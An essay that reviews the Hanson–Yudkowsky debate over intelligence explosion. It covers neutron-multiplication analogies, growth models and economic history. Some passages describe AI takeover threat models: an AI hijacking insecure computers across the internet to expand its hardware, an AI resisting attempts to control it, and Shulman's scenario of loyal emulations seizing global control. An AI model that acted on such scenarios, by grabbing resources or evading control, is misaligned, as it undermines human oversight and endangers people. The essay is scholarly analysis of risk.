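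Fermi calculated that the pile's neutron multiplication factor, k, would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942 his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each time the radiation rose and levelled off, until the last stage, when k reached 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that a gradual change in the parts can abruptly change the behaviour of the whole, and that someone who expected the pile to behave much the same with 57 layers as with 56 would have been badly wrong.

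For a self-improving program, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. Suppose an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, makes itself 20% faster. The extra speed lets it find a few more savings worth 4%, which lead to another 0.8%. The gains level off at a total of 25%. Here k is 0.2, and the total is the first gain divided by 1 − k.

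The same reasoning explains why clever companies do not take over the world. Suppose a firm makes only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the other 99% from suppliers, universities and competitors. If it makes its own researchers 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky used this to explain why Engelbart's tools had not led to runaway improvement. He agreed with Hanson that a company like UberTool would fail, but disagreed about a machine that could do nearly all of the relevant research itself, because it would keep nearly the whole 50% gain and could build on it.

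Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out three possibilities. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which each improvement takes far more effort than the last and AI changes little. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which the economy speeds up but remains shared. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1 and each cycle is short, the result is an explosion.

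The length of the cycle matters because about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, after other fragments had decayed. Without these, k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. Had k been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must build a chip factory before each improvement resembles Fermi's pile, while one that can rewrite its code or rent more computers resembles the faster, hypothetical pile. Yudkowsky noted that gaining 0.1% an hour is vastly better than multiplying one's investment by a hundred in a year. The hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year.

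Yudkowsky warned that Fermi's atomic pile was an illustration and proved nothing about minds. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor, in advance, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a mind. An AI that wanted to keep growing might also resist attempts to control it, which uranium does not do.

### When growth runs away

Yudkowsky replaced an equation in which progress depends on time, y = f(t), with one in which the rate of progress depends on the progress made so far, dy/dt = f(y). If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the bond yields a total of $10, then $20, then $30. Reinvesting the interest turns this straight line into an exponential. The same substitution turns an exponential into dy/dt = eʸ, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky did not mean that literally, and said that he did not think anyone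 could describe a real AI by solving such equations.

A simple equation still helps to show what his threshold involves. As an illustration only, let A be an AI's present ability, starting at 1, and let it improve at the rate

dA/dt = cAʳ

The constant c scales the rate of improvement, and the exponent r determines how much that rate rises with the system's ability. Doubling the system's ability doubles the rate if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. In the table, c is 0.1 per year, so ability initially grows at 10% a year in every case.

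| r | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 5,120 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 187 years |
| 0.9 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 8.2 years | 13.4 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 3 months |
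| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 4 days |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. That time is 20 years when r is 1.5 and 10 years when r is 2. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives the exact solution and recalls his surprise that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity, a point where the modelled quantity becomes infinite.

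Yudkowsky held that folding a complicated chain of such equations in on itself should make it "either flatline or blow up". Steady, moderate growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole. The table partly supports this, since only one value of r gives a constant doubling time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, likewise found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in then-current models.

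But the keyhole is wider than he suggested. In the table, ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times more able. That takes 100 years if r is 0.9, 69 years if it is 1 and 50 years if it is 1.1, so the longest time is only twice the shortest. The outcomes divide sharply only if growth continues for very many doublings or r is well away from 1. Even when r is below 1, growth levels off only if the possible improvements run out, as the compiler's do. The value of r also depends on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed scale. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale.

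Goetz, a reader of "Recursive Self-Improvement", said the post's most important and controversial claim was that self-improvement either flatlines or blows up. He found this convincing only if nothing in the process resists growth as it speeds up, which he thought unlikely.

Economists had been working on a version of this problem for years. When Yudkowsky wrote in November that they seemed not to ask where discoveries come from, Hanson and another reader pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, and he withdrew the remark. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows how one such model yields the exponent r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently they use them. Then r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ is the benefit of having more researchers at once and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is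 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth runs away. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and growth slows down. Whether the result is flat or foom then depends on whether extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty hurts, which people can in principle measure.

Ord also finds a type of growth that the equation above leaves out. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ability that starts at 2 would be 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. A real singularity requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If every round takes a month, there will be no singularity, however large each improvement is. This barely weakens Yudkowsky's case, which needed only a very large rise in a short time, but it means the speed of a foom depends heavily on how quickly an AI can turn one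 improvement into the next.

The delay plays a similar part in a recent successor to k. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to the whole process of AI research, including the people in it. Burtsev's R is the extra research productivity that a gain in AI ability produces, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. Its growth rate cannot exceed the logarithm of R divided by the length of a cycle, however much money and computing power researchers add. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain needs at least ten months to double. To double it in a week, a cycle would have to last about four days.

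Burtsev's model keeps Yudkowsky's threshold but makes crossing it less dramatic. When R first passes 1, an observer could mistake the change for ordinary progress, and rising difficulty can later bring R back below 1 and end the runaway. Projects can also cross the threshold jointly. Suppose each of two laboratories gets a return of 0.6 from its own gains and 0.5 from the other's. Neither would run away alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. That would be the kind of shared foom that Hanson found more plausible.

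### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky turned to human evolution for evidence of which side of the threshold real minds are on. People often objected that each step up in intelligence might take exponentially more work. He answered that selection pressure on our ancestors' brains had been roughly constant, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, so human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. If a blind process met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, he saw little reason for an intelligent designer to meet them there.

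Yudkowsky presented the argument as a dialogue set before there were any people. A believer predicts that brains will one day design complex machines far faster than evolution does. A sceptic replies that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the species that is supposed to take over, so they will be 95% as good at trading ideas, and no single species will pull ahead. The sceptic's reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion turns out to be completely wrong. Hanson replied by repeating his earlier argument that the other apes had no way to copy early humans, which leaves open whether anyone could copy an AI.

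In 2013 Yudkowsky also addressed a weakness in this evidence. As our ancestors came to compete more with their wits, selection on brains probably grew stronger, so steady progress over time could hide shrinking returns to each unit of selection. He replied with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through a whole population of size N is about 2s, and it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. Among half a million individuals, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750. So if improvements to the brain had begun to bring much smaller benefits, evolution would have almost stopped producing them.

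He admitted one exception. If everyone prefers the wittiest mate, a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one, and fitness would then overstate how much minds had improved. He also warned against inferring intelligence directly from brain size. When announcing the 2013 report, Yudkowsky suggested that hominid brains grew because better wiring had made extra brain tissue more worth having.

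Another difficulty is that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so a nearly impossible step might look easy in hindsight. Yudkowsky replied that such steps should be spread about evenly over a planet's history, and that the few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short to contain one. An earlier step might well have been that hard, but steps that are hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. For example, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because a partly formed wheel is no use to an animal. Yudkowsky would have been astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI as clever as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

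The argument is good evidence against a barrier to improvement just below human level, but weaker evidence about what lies above it, where there is no fossil record. For that, Yudkowsky turned to psychology. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that the brain's design leaves plenty of room for improvement. Even steady returns do not guarantee a foom, however. By his own bond example, a process that makes linear progress under constant effort grows exponentially when its gains are reinvested, and ordinary exponential growth is only the borderline case. To argue for more than that, he needed the other half of the record, in which nearly constant brains produced exponential or faster growth in technology, and he needed computers to account for the speed.

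### How an AI might cross the threshold

Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff", of 2 December 2008, explains where the speed might come from. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into badly protected computers across the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. If ten thousand times the computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. But every later improvement to its code now runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so each one is worth more and is more likely to lead to another. Adding computers is like adding uranium to a nuclear pile. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might expand its hardware five-thousandfold in five minutes.

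AI research had also not learned to make full use of processor speed. A neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallelism only makes up for its slowness, and that a medium-sized cluster with the right program could think much faster than a human. If so, replacing a poor theory of intelligence with a good one would let AI benefit from decades of hardware progress at once.

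Yudkowsky expected the sharpest acceleration when an AI became able to do AI theory, which meant being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook and not just speed up its own code. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the level of a competent human researcher, though he called the guess untrustworthy. In 2013 he allowed that sustained self-improvement might take seconds, days, months or years to reach superintelligence.

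Yudkowsky declined to predict the curve in numbers, because it would be full of bottlenecks and windfalls that self-improvement would exaggerate. The next day he listed what his analysis ruled out. One case was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stops. Another was an AI that programmers push up to human level, then to the level of a very clever person and then a little beyond, with its intelligence still rising smoothly and the AI still not understanding its own workings. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

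## Which past events count as similar

Yudkowsky's refusal to put numbers on a foom followed from a view of forecasting he had set out on 18 November. He divided problems into three kinds. What he called the strong inside view works when every part behaves predictably, as with a moon rocket, so engineers can calculate a result nobody has seen before. The outside view does better when a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too hopeful. A builder using it asks how long similar projects took and ignores the reasons why this one seems different. The third kind of problem is new because the underlying causes have changed, so people who try the outside view end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For these problems he recommended the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose conclusions, and only when the considerations lean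 heavily to one side.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He would not have bet against someone who extended the graph from 2008 to 2015. He objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because the trend had been produced by human engineers, whose neurons all ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress should speed up. He would not say by how much, or whether the curve would still be exponential.

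Hanson gave his series of growth modes a quarter to a half chance of not continuing, so a break would bring him "only one or two bits of surprise", about as much as seeing a coin land heads once or twice in a row. He was thus much less committed to the trend than Yudkowsky's complaints about graphs implied. His figure of under 1% for a foom therefore cannot come from the trend alone. If the trend might easily break, he needed another reason to think that few of the possible breaks would be fooms, and he relied on his argument that improvements spread.

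Yudkowsky admitted that his method also had a weakness. He could not think of a historical case in which a trend and a causal argument had led to different predictions, so he had no record of which is usually right.

### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface resemblance and deep causes. He replied the next day that everyone reasons with abstractions, which leave out some details, and that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length, the mass of its head and the energy of its recoil. Knowing only that it is long and conducts electricity is enough to see that nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm. A decorator might sensibly compare its texture and colour with those of a mask, but that comparison wouldn't help someone packing a toolbox. Hanson thought the right abstractions for the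 arrival of machine minds came from research on innovation and economic growth. In those terms, the arrival of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

Yudkowsky answered that most of the argument lies in choosing the group. Hanson had been using the word "singularity" for each of the great jumps in growth. Yudkowsky wrote that to apply it to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI is "very nearly to finish your ...". His alternative was reasoning from causes, which he illustrated with the death of Socrates. One person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist who had never seen a poisoning could predict the same death from what coniine, the poison in hemlock, does where nerves meet muscles. The chemist's method can also predict events unlike any before them. Yudkowsky argued that even Hanson's toolbox depends on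 this method. A thin ten-foot pin has little mass or volume, but anyone who imagines packing it sees that its shape matters too.

Yudkowsky's best example was the origin of life. For billions of years nothing in the universe had copied itself with small errors, so no earlier event resembled what the first replicator set off. Atoms still behaved as they always had, and someone who understood them well enough could in principle have seen that a search for better replicators was about to begin. Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have predicted specific results of that search, such as squirrels.

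Hanson accepted this history, but on 3 December he added that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar things, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to the distant future. A theory of Einstein's genius, for instance, should first explain ordinary flashes of insight. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it existed. In a reprinted comment, Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence "to do a decent job", so his rule would have been little help with at least one of the events in his own series.

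Yudkowsky demanded the same rigour of economics. A single set of data can fit several theories that give different forecasts. Moore's law might describe how computing power rises with time, with spending on factories and research (which could have grown even faster), or with the effort of researchers who think at a fixed speed. All three theories could fit the record up to 2008, but their forecasts diverge once the researchers themselves are programs running on the chips.

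Yudkowsky therefore asked which tested abstraction Hanson could use to predict how Moore's law would have gone if computers had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher from 1970. Hanson pointed to his own model, which he called "early and crude". In it, machines do people's work and productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the model allowed for more minds but not for faster ones. A hundred times as many scientists achieve less than the same scientists working a hundred times as long, because each round of research builds on the best ideas of the last. Hanson explained that economists start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours and their speed, but he agreed that a model could reasonably treat research differently. So the economist's well-tested tools also needed a new assumption on the point in dispute.

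### Hanson's test of the optimisation view

Hanson had already tried in June to check Yudkowsky's version of history against the evidence. Yudkowsky had written that rare changes to the optimising process itself, such as sex or science, begin new epochs in which everything goes faster. Hanson inferred that the largest jumps in growth should come with a wholly new process (natural selection or human culture) and the next largest with improvements to such a process, such as cells, sex, writing and science. All other innovations should matter less.

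He compared the ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record. Yudkowsky later went through the same list.

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | A meta-level change if sex is one, though partly "a matter of taste" |
| Bacteria-like cells in filaments | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | The standard example of a meta-level change |
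| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | Opened a huge range of new designs without changing how evolution works |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five as improvements to the process and none as a new process. Because the fossil record is poor, he concluded only that it did not strongly support the ranking. He thought the recent evidence was clearer. Humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor, whereas the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have sped it up far more than the others did. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson concluded that an AI might likewise be able to change every part of itself and still lack the wisdom to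 make useful changes.

In November Yudkowsky replied that it had never occurred to him to derive such predictions, and that growth rates do not measure optimisation. A new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day but hunts 20% better will replace the old kind, and if the supply of rabbits stays the same, there will then be about 9% fewer wolves. Better weapons can likewise reduce a human population. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast a process finds good designs. For evolution, that might be the time a new adaptation takes to displace an old one after conditions change.

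Complexity is no easier to use as a measure. The biologist George Williams pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke, which changes form repeatedly as it passes through water, snails, grass and sheep, has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog. Yudkowsky could not say whether the invention of sex should have led to more species or fewer.

He also rejected the ranking. In his view, the speed of optimisation depends on how good the nearby designs are, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the process uses them. An innovation can therefore have an enormous effect without changing the search process, by opening up a rich new area to search. He expected meta-level changes to be rare in the record anyway, because natural selection keeps only what helps within a generation or two. Faster evolution later on, for example, cannot be the reason sex spread.

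This is better biology than the ranking but much harder to test. Someone who can adjust three quantities, none of which has an agreed measure, can fit almost any sequence of events. When Yudkowsky reached DNA, he joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". Hanson asked why anyone should worry about a future meta-level change if past ones bore no clear relation to past accelerations. Yudkowsky answered that a theory has to fit the data closely only if it must yield numbers. He wanted to ask only obvious questions, such as whether to expect fossil rabbits from before the first animals. But one of the questions he considered obvious was whether an AI's growth would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. The answer depends on how strongly each improvement helps the next, which nobody had measured.

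Hanson's approach produces forecasts that can turn out wrong, but it rests on a large assumption. His growth paper treats each speed-up as a new draw from a fixed distribution, so that past speed-ups can be used to predict the next. There were only three, and their causes were very different: bigger brains, domesticated crops and networks of specialists. If an AI that redesigns itself is yet another kind of cause, we can learn little about it from those three.

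### UberTool and Engelbart

Both men applied their methods to one case in detail. Hanson began with UberTool, his imaginary company. He said that one tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. If tool A aids B, B aids C and C aids A, all three can improve together in what he called a storm. He said that storms usually die out, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's managers think they have found another. They intend to spend millions on it, sell a few minor patents and keep the important tools for their own developers.

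Yudkowsky thought a company trying to take over the world would need something on the scale of the invention of brains or industry. He would also be suspicious if its managers talked about return on investment, since people who really expected to take over the world would not talk that way.

Hanson's real example was Engelbart, whose team had built the mouse and other tools for making better tools. These tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson could not recall any small team that had suddenly become powerful in this way. He asked why, if nobody would believe UberTool's plan, anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AIs, or a single one.

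Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the comparison more seriously after reading the opening of Engelbart's 1962 paper, and on 26 November he argued that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking consists of handling visible symbols and underestimated the work that the brain does out of sight. Cutting and pasting saves a writer some trouble with the typewriter, but it does not supply better arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the mental work of writing goes into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%, and only that 2% could help anyone invent the next tool.

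Engelbart's tools also could not make their users as capable as Engelbart. Yudkowsky cited the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, on which 43 people at Microsoft had a say. They argued for more than a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. For all these reasons, k, the further improvement that each improvement makes possible, was far below 1. Yudkowsky remarked that computer mice did take over the world, but through a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth.

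Hanson asked incredulously whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only gains people can reinvest in better tools matter for a foom, and that most office work does not count. He said some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor that can be used without a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

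His percentages were guesses, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. Even if he guessed well, the case cannot settle the argument, because both accounts predict that Engelbart would fail. In Hanson's account, the team lacked the thousands of small insights that a large community supplies, and in Yudkowsky's account, its tools did too little of the thinking. The accounts predict different outcomes only for a team whose tools do most of the thinking. Hanson would expect that team to still need the community, while Yudkowsky would expect it to outpace the community without its help. No such team existed in 1968 or in 2008. Engelbart's failure shows that an early start, the right vision and tools for making tools are not enough, so anyone who predicts a foom has to say how much of the research the machine will do.

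### Separate modes or one accelerating curve

On 4 December Hanson returned to the long-run record. He compared Yudkowsky's forecast to business plans that promise "hockey-stick" growth, slow at first and then explosive, which few companies achieve. He wrote that human history is the strongest evidence that growth can accelerate for long. But that acceleration came in "three sudden growth-rate jumps", so he would look for another jump rather than a curve that bends steadily upwards. Researchers have since examined whether the record contains such jumps.

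The rival theory is older than the debate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population figures with a curve on which growth speeds up as population rises. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output with more careful statistics. Roughly, the model is

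growth rate = s × yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s sets the scale and δ allows for influences such as depreciation. If B is above 0, output tends towards infinity in a finite time, as happens in the equation for a self-improving AI when r is above 1. Roodman put B at 0.55, using estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. The median date for output to reach infinity is 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, but thought that output might still rise enormously, or collapse.

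On a graph drawn to suit this model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples in a nearly straight line. Roodman found that the ripples were not random, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence against Hanson's modes. Output moved progressively higher within the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and its position in that range has fallen steadily since 1960. The model also fails badly when he fits it to output per person, where the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

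Hanson's modes fit the data more closely than a simple hyperbola does, but his preferred formula has eight adjustable numbers, which make a close fit easier to achieve, while the hyperbola has about three. He did not test whether the remaining errors were random, though he noticed that they came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman also objected that he knew of no simple theory in which the present state of an economy gives rise to separate modes. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the industrial economy was already growing among our ancestors two million years ago, too small for anyone to notice. Roodman nevertheless accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

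Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that the data from before modern times are mostly not good enough to support continuous acceleration. The figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seemed to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series uses the same population estimates for those millennia, so it has the same weakness.

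The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favoured continuous acceleration, showed in the comments that the evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on the estimated population in AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would give 13,000-fold growth over the ten thousand years before AD 1. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up long before there were factories. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is believable without any early acceleration.

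Another reader warned that geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one tribe wipes out and replaces another. Hanson's earliest population figures came from genetic research, so his doubling time for the hunting era is also uncertain.

Others read these uncertain figures more favourably. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots DeLong's series and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky judges accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

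Garfinkel leaned towards a third possibility, that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change that removed some barrier to growth. It began in and around Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. The theory that growth speeds up because more people have more ideas does not easily explain this. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, and Garfinkel listed several other differences between farming and industrial societies, from schooling to financial institutions. Christiano answered that a long list of causes is a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all shift together.

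The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that a spectacular advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was agricultural. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that output is a poor measure of how fast people find better designs.

Continuous acceleration would give Yudkowsky a precedent for growth that feeds on itself, but it would help his case less than it seems to, because the feedback ran through millions of people sharing ideas. That is closer to a global takeoff than to a foom. A one-off Industrial Revolution would do more harm to Hanson's case. If farming and industry had unrelated causes, they are not examples of a common pattern, and his doubling time of weeks loses its basis. Another jump could still be likely. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps should by themselves suggest a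 better than even chance of at least one more.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, offers an explanation of why growth stopped accelerating. It uses models in which new ideas become harder to find and growth keeps accelerating only if more output leads to more people. For most of history it did, but in the twentieth century birth rates fell as countries grew richer. Machines that could do people's work would restore the link, because a richer economy could build more of them.

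The 1960 population forecast therefore comes close to the kind of case that Yudkowsky had been unable to think of, in which a trend fails because an underlying cause changes. But it doesn't show that causal reasoning works better, because von Foerster and his colleagues also had a causal argument, that people in larger populations copy and build on one another's innovations, and it led them to the same date.

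## How each story's form favours its ending

Besides arguing about growth records and causes, Hanson and Yudkowsky each told the arrival of machine intelligence as a story. They chose different characters, measured different things and ended their stories at different points. These choices made each man's ending look more natural than his evidence alone would have.

| | Hanson's economic story | Yudkowsky's agentic story |
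|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Investors, rival projects, regulators, buyers | One process that finds good designs, later one AI |
| What the author measures | Costs, wages, total output | How well the process finds rare good designs |
| Clock | Calendar time | Steps of search or thought |
| Start | A project becomes worth funding | A process begins to build on its own results |
| End | Growth settles at a new steady rate | One lineage or mind decides what happens next |
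| What is missing | What the emulations want and might do together | Competitors, suppliers, customers, courts |

Hanson made his own comparison on 9 December 2008. He described his view as a dry account of small individuals shaped by "a vast historical machine of impersonal competitive forces", and Yudkowsky's as a "grand inspiring saga" in which a few geniuses build a god and the fate of the universe depends on what they taught it to love. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly". The posts the two men wrote before they began describing each other are a better guide.

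### One molecule and dozens of firms

"The First World Takeover", which Yudkowsky posted on 19 November, is about the origin of life. For nine billion years stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned longer passed nothing on to the next one. Yudkowsky calls this the Age of Boredom. There was plenty of hydrogen, but no process built on its earlier results. Then a molecule, perhaps a short strand of RNA, happened to copy itself. If the chance of finding such a molecule was one in 10³⁰ and the first one made ten billion copies, the chance of finding one would rise to one in 10²⁰. Yudkowsky thought the copying mistakes mattered much more than this. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so the process kept finding improvements close to designs that already worked.

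He then asks the reader to ignore quantity. Any mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the copies of the first replicator. Replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have advanced life by billions of years, because those cells contain the results of all the evolutionary searching in between, even though measuring life by weight would have shown a disastrous loss.

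In this story, only the replicator affects the outcome. Yudkowsky says the question of trading improvements could not arise because "there were no partners from outside". He mentions rival replicators only in a parenthesis, to say there probably weren't any.

The ending of Yudkowsky's story about the first replicator depends on where he stops. Everything alive descends from that one molecule, which makes life a clear case of a lone winner. But its descendants have been eating one another for billions of years, and none of them controls the rest. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he writes that it was evolution, rather than the replicator, that took over the world, since few copies of the first replicator are still around. Whether the history has one winner or billions of competitors depends on whether one counts lineages or organisms. For AI, the ending similarly depends on whether a system's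 copies and successors would stay on the same side. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently clever AI to keep its values fixed while it changed everything else, which the first replicator had no means of doing.

Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's history, adding only that life had probably begun before the Earth existed. He joked that 21 years of marriage had taught him not to pick fights about tone or emphasis, although much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about emphasis.

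Hanson's own scenario, "Emulations Go Foom", followed three days later. It has a large cast of investors, "dozens of groups", suppliers, marketers and regulators. The closest it has to a hero is "the lead project", which is identified only by its position in a race. The emulations end up doing most of the work but make almost no decisions. Hanson writes that the faster ones "would be allocated to priority projects", without saying who allocates them or whether they agree. Yudkowsky noticed this at once, and could not believe that minds faster, smarter and far more numerous than their owners would accept it "for more than a week of bio time", meaning a week as biological humans experience it.

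### What a total cannot show

Total output is a poor way to detect a lone winner. Suppose one project produces a hundred-thousandth of world output and doubles every week, while the rest of the economy doubles every 15 years. After ten weeks, the project produces about 1% of the total. World output has risen by about 2% instead of the roughly 1% it would have risen without the project, a difference few economists would notice. Seven weeks later, the project produces more than everyone else combined.

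Now suppose a hundred projects each start at a hundredth of that size and double at the same rate. The graph of world output is the same. We couldn't tell from even a perfect forecast of the total whether the takeoff would be local or global, so Hanson needed his separate argument that improvements leak and trading partners share the gains.

Yudkowsky's measure has the opposite weakness. Someone who follows one mind's growing abilities will spot a coming takeover early, but may forget to ask who makes its chips, who copies its methods and who can refuse to deal with it. Hanson's story includes all these people from the start.

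### The same economy with loyal workers

Carl Shulman's comments on the emulation scenario, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, make a good test because they keep much of Hanson's story, including emulations, markets and competing projects. Shulman changes whom the leading project scans.

In Shulman's first version, a company copies a few clever people who know the field and share an ideology. It could once have hired thousands of experts, but now it has millions, all with the same aims. The copies buy up much of the world's hardware, make themselves perhaps ten times cheaper to run, and use their wealth to make deals with governments. He wrote that copying gives a cartel "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

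In his second version, a government does this with a large share of the world's computers. It scans only able and loyal people. It tests their loyalty on copies, destroying some in the process, and regularly restores the others from saved versions so that their values do not drift. Some copies run military robots and watch the population, while others do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. Within days they can extend their control to the rest of the planet.

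Shulman put the research part into a small model on the same day. Let s be the project's knowledge, measured in years of research, h the amount of hardware it has, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The researchers add to the project's knowledge, and the knowledge lets the same hardware run more researchers. As with a self-improving AI, growth is steady only in one special case, which here is when e rises in proportion to s. In that case, ten times the hardware makes knowledge double ten times as fast. Shulman thought a state could make h enormous overnight by giving the project the country's server farms.

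This equation does not include customers. Shulman's project keeps its emulations in-house and sells the music, games and books they write, without disclosing their source. These products don't reveal the project's secrets, so rivals lose one of the main ways Hanson expected them to catch up.

Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects would have little reason to select for loyalty, and that learning to change human nature would take time. He admitted that an "economically powerful Stalin" might run a project as Shulman described, and proposed that they agree to avoid that. Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology in private hands. He added that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might follow the same plan, for fear of what would happen if someone else did so first.

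Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. The economist James Miller said he did. If people can live as long as their energy lasts, he argued, a selfish person may gain by killing everyone who shares the supply. Hanson replied that war had become rare and that emulations, unlike nuclear weapons, are useful for much besides war. Firms would adopt them for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology.

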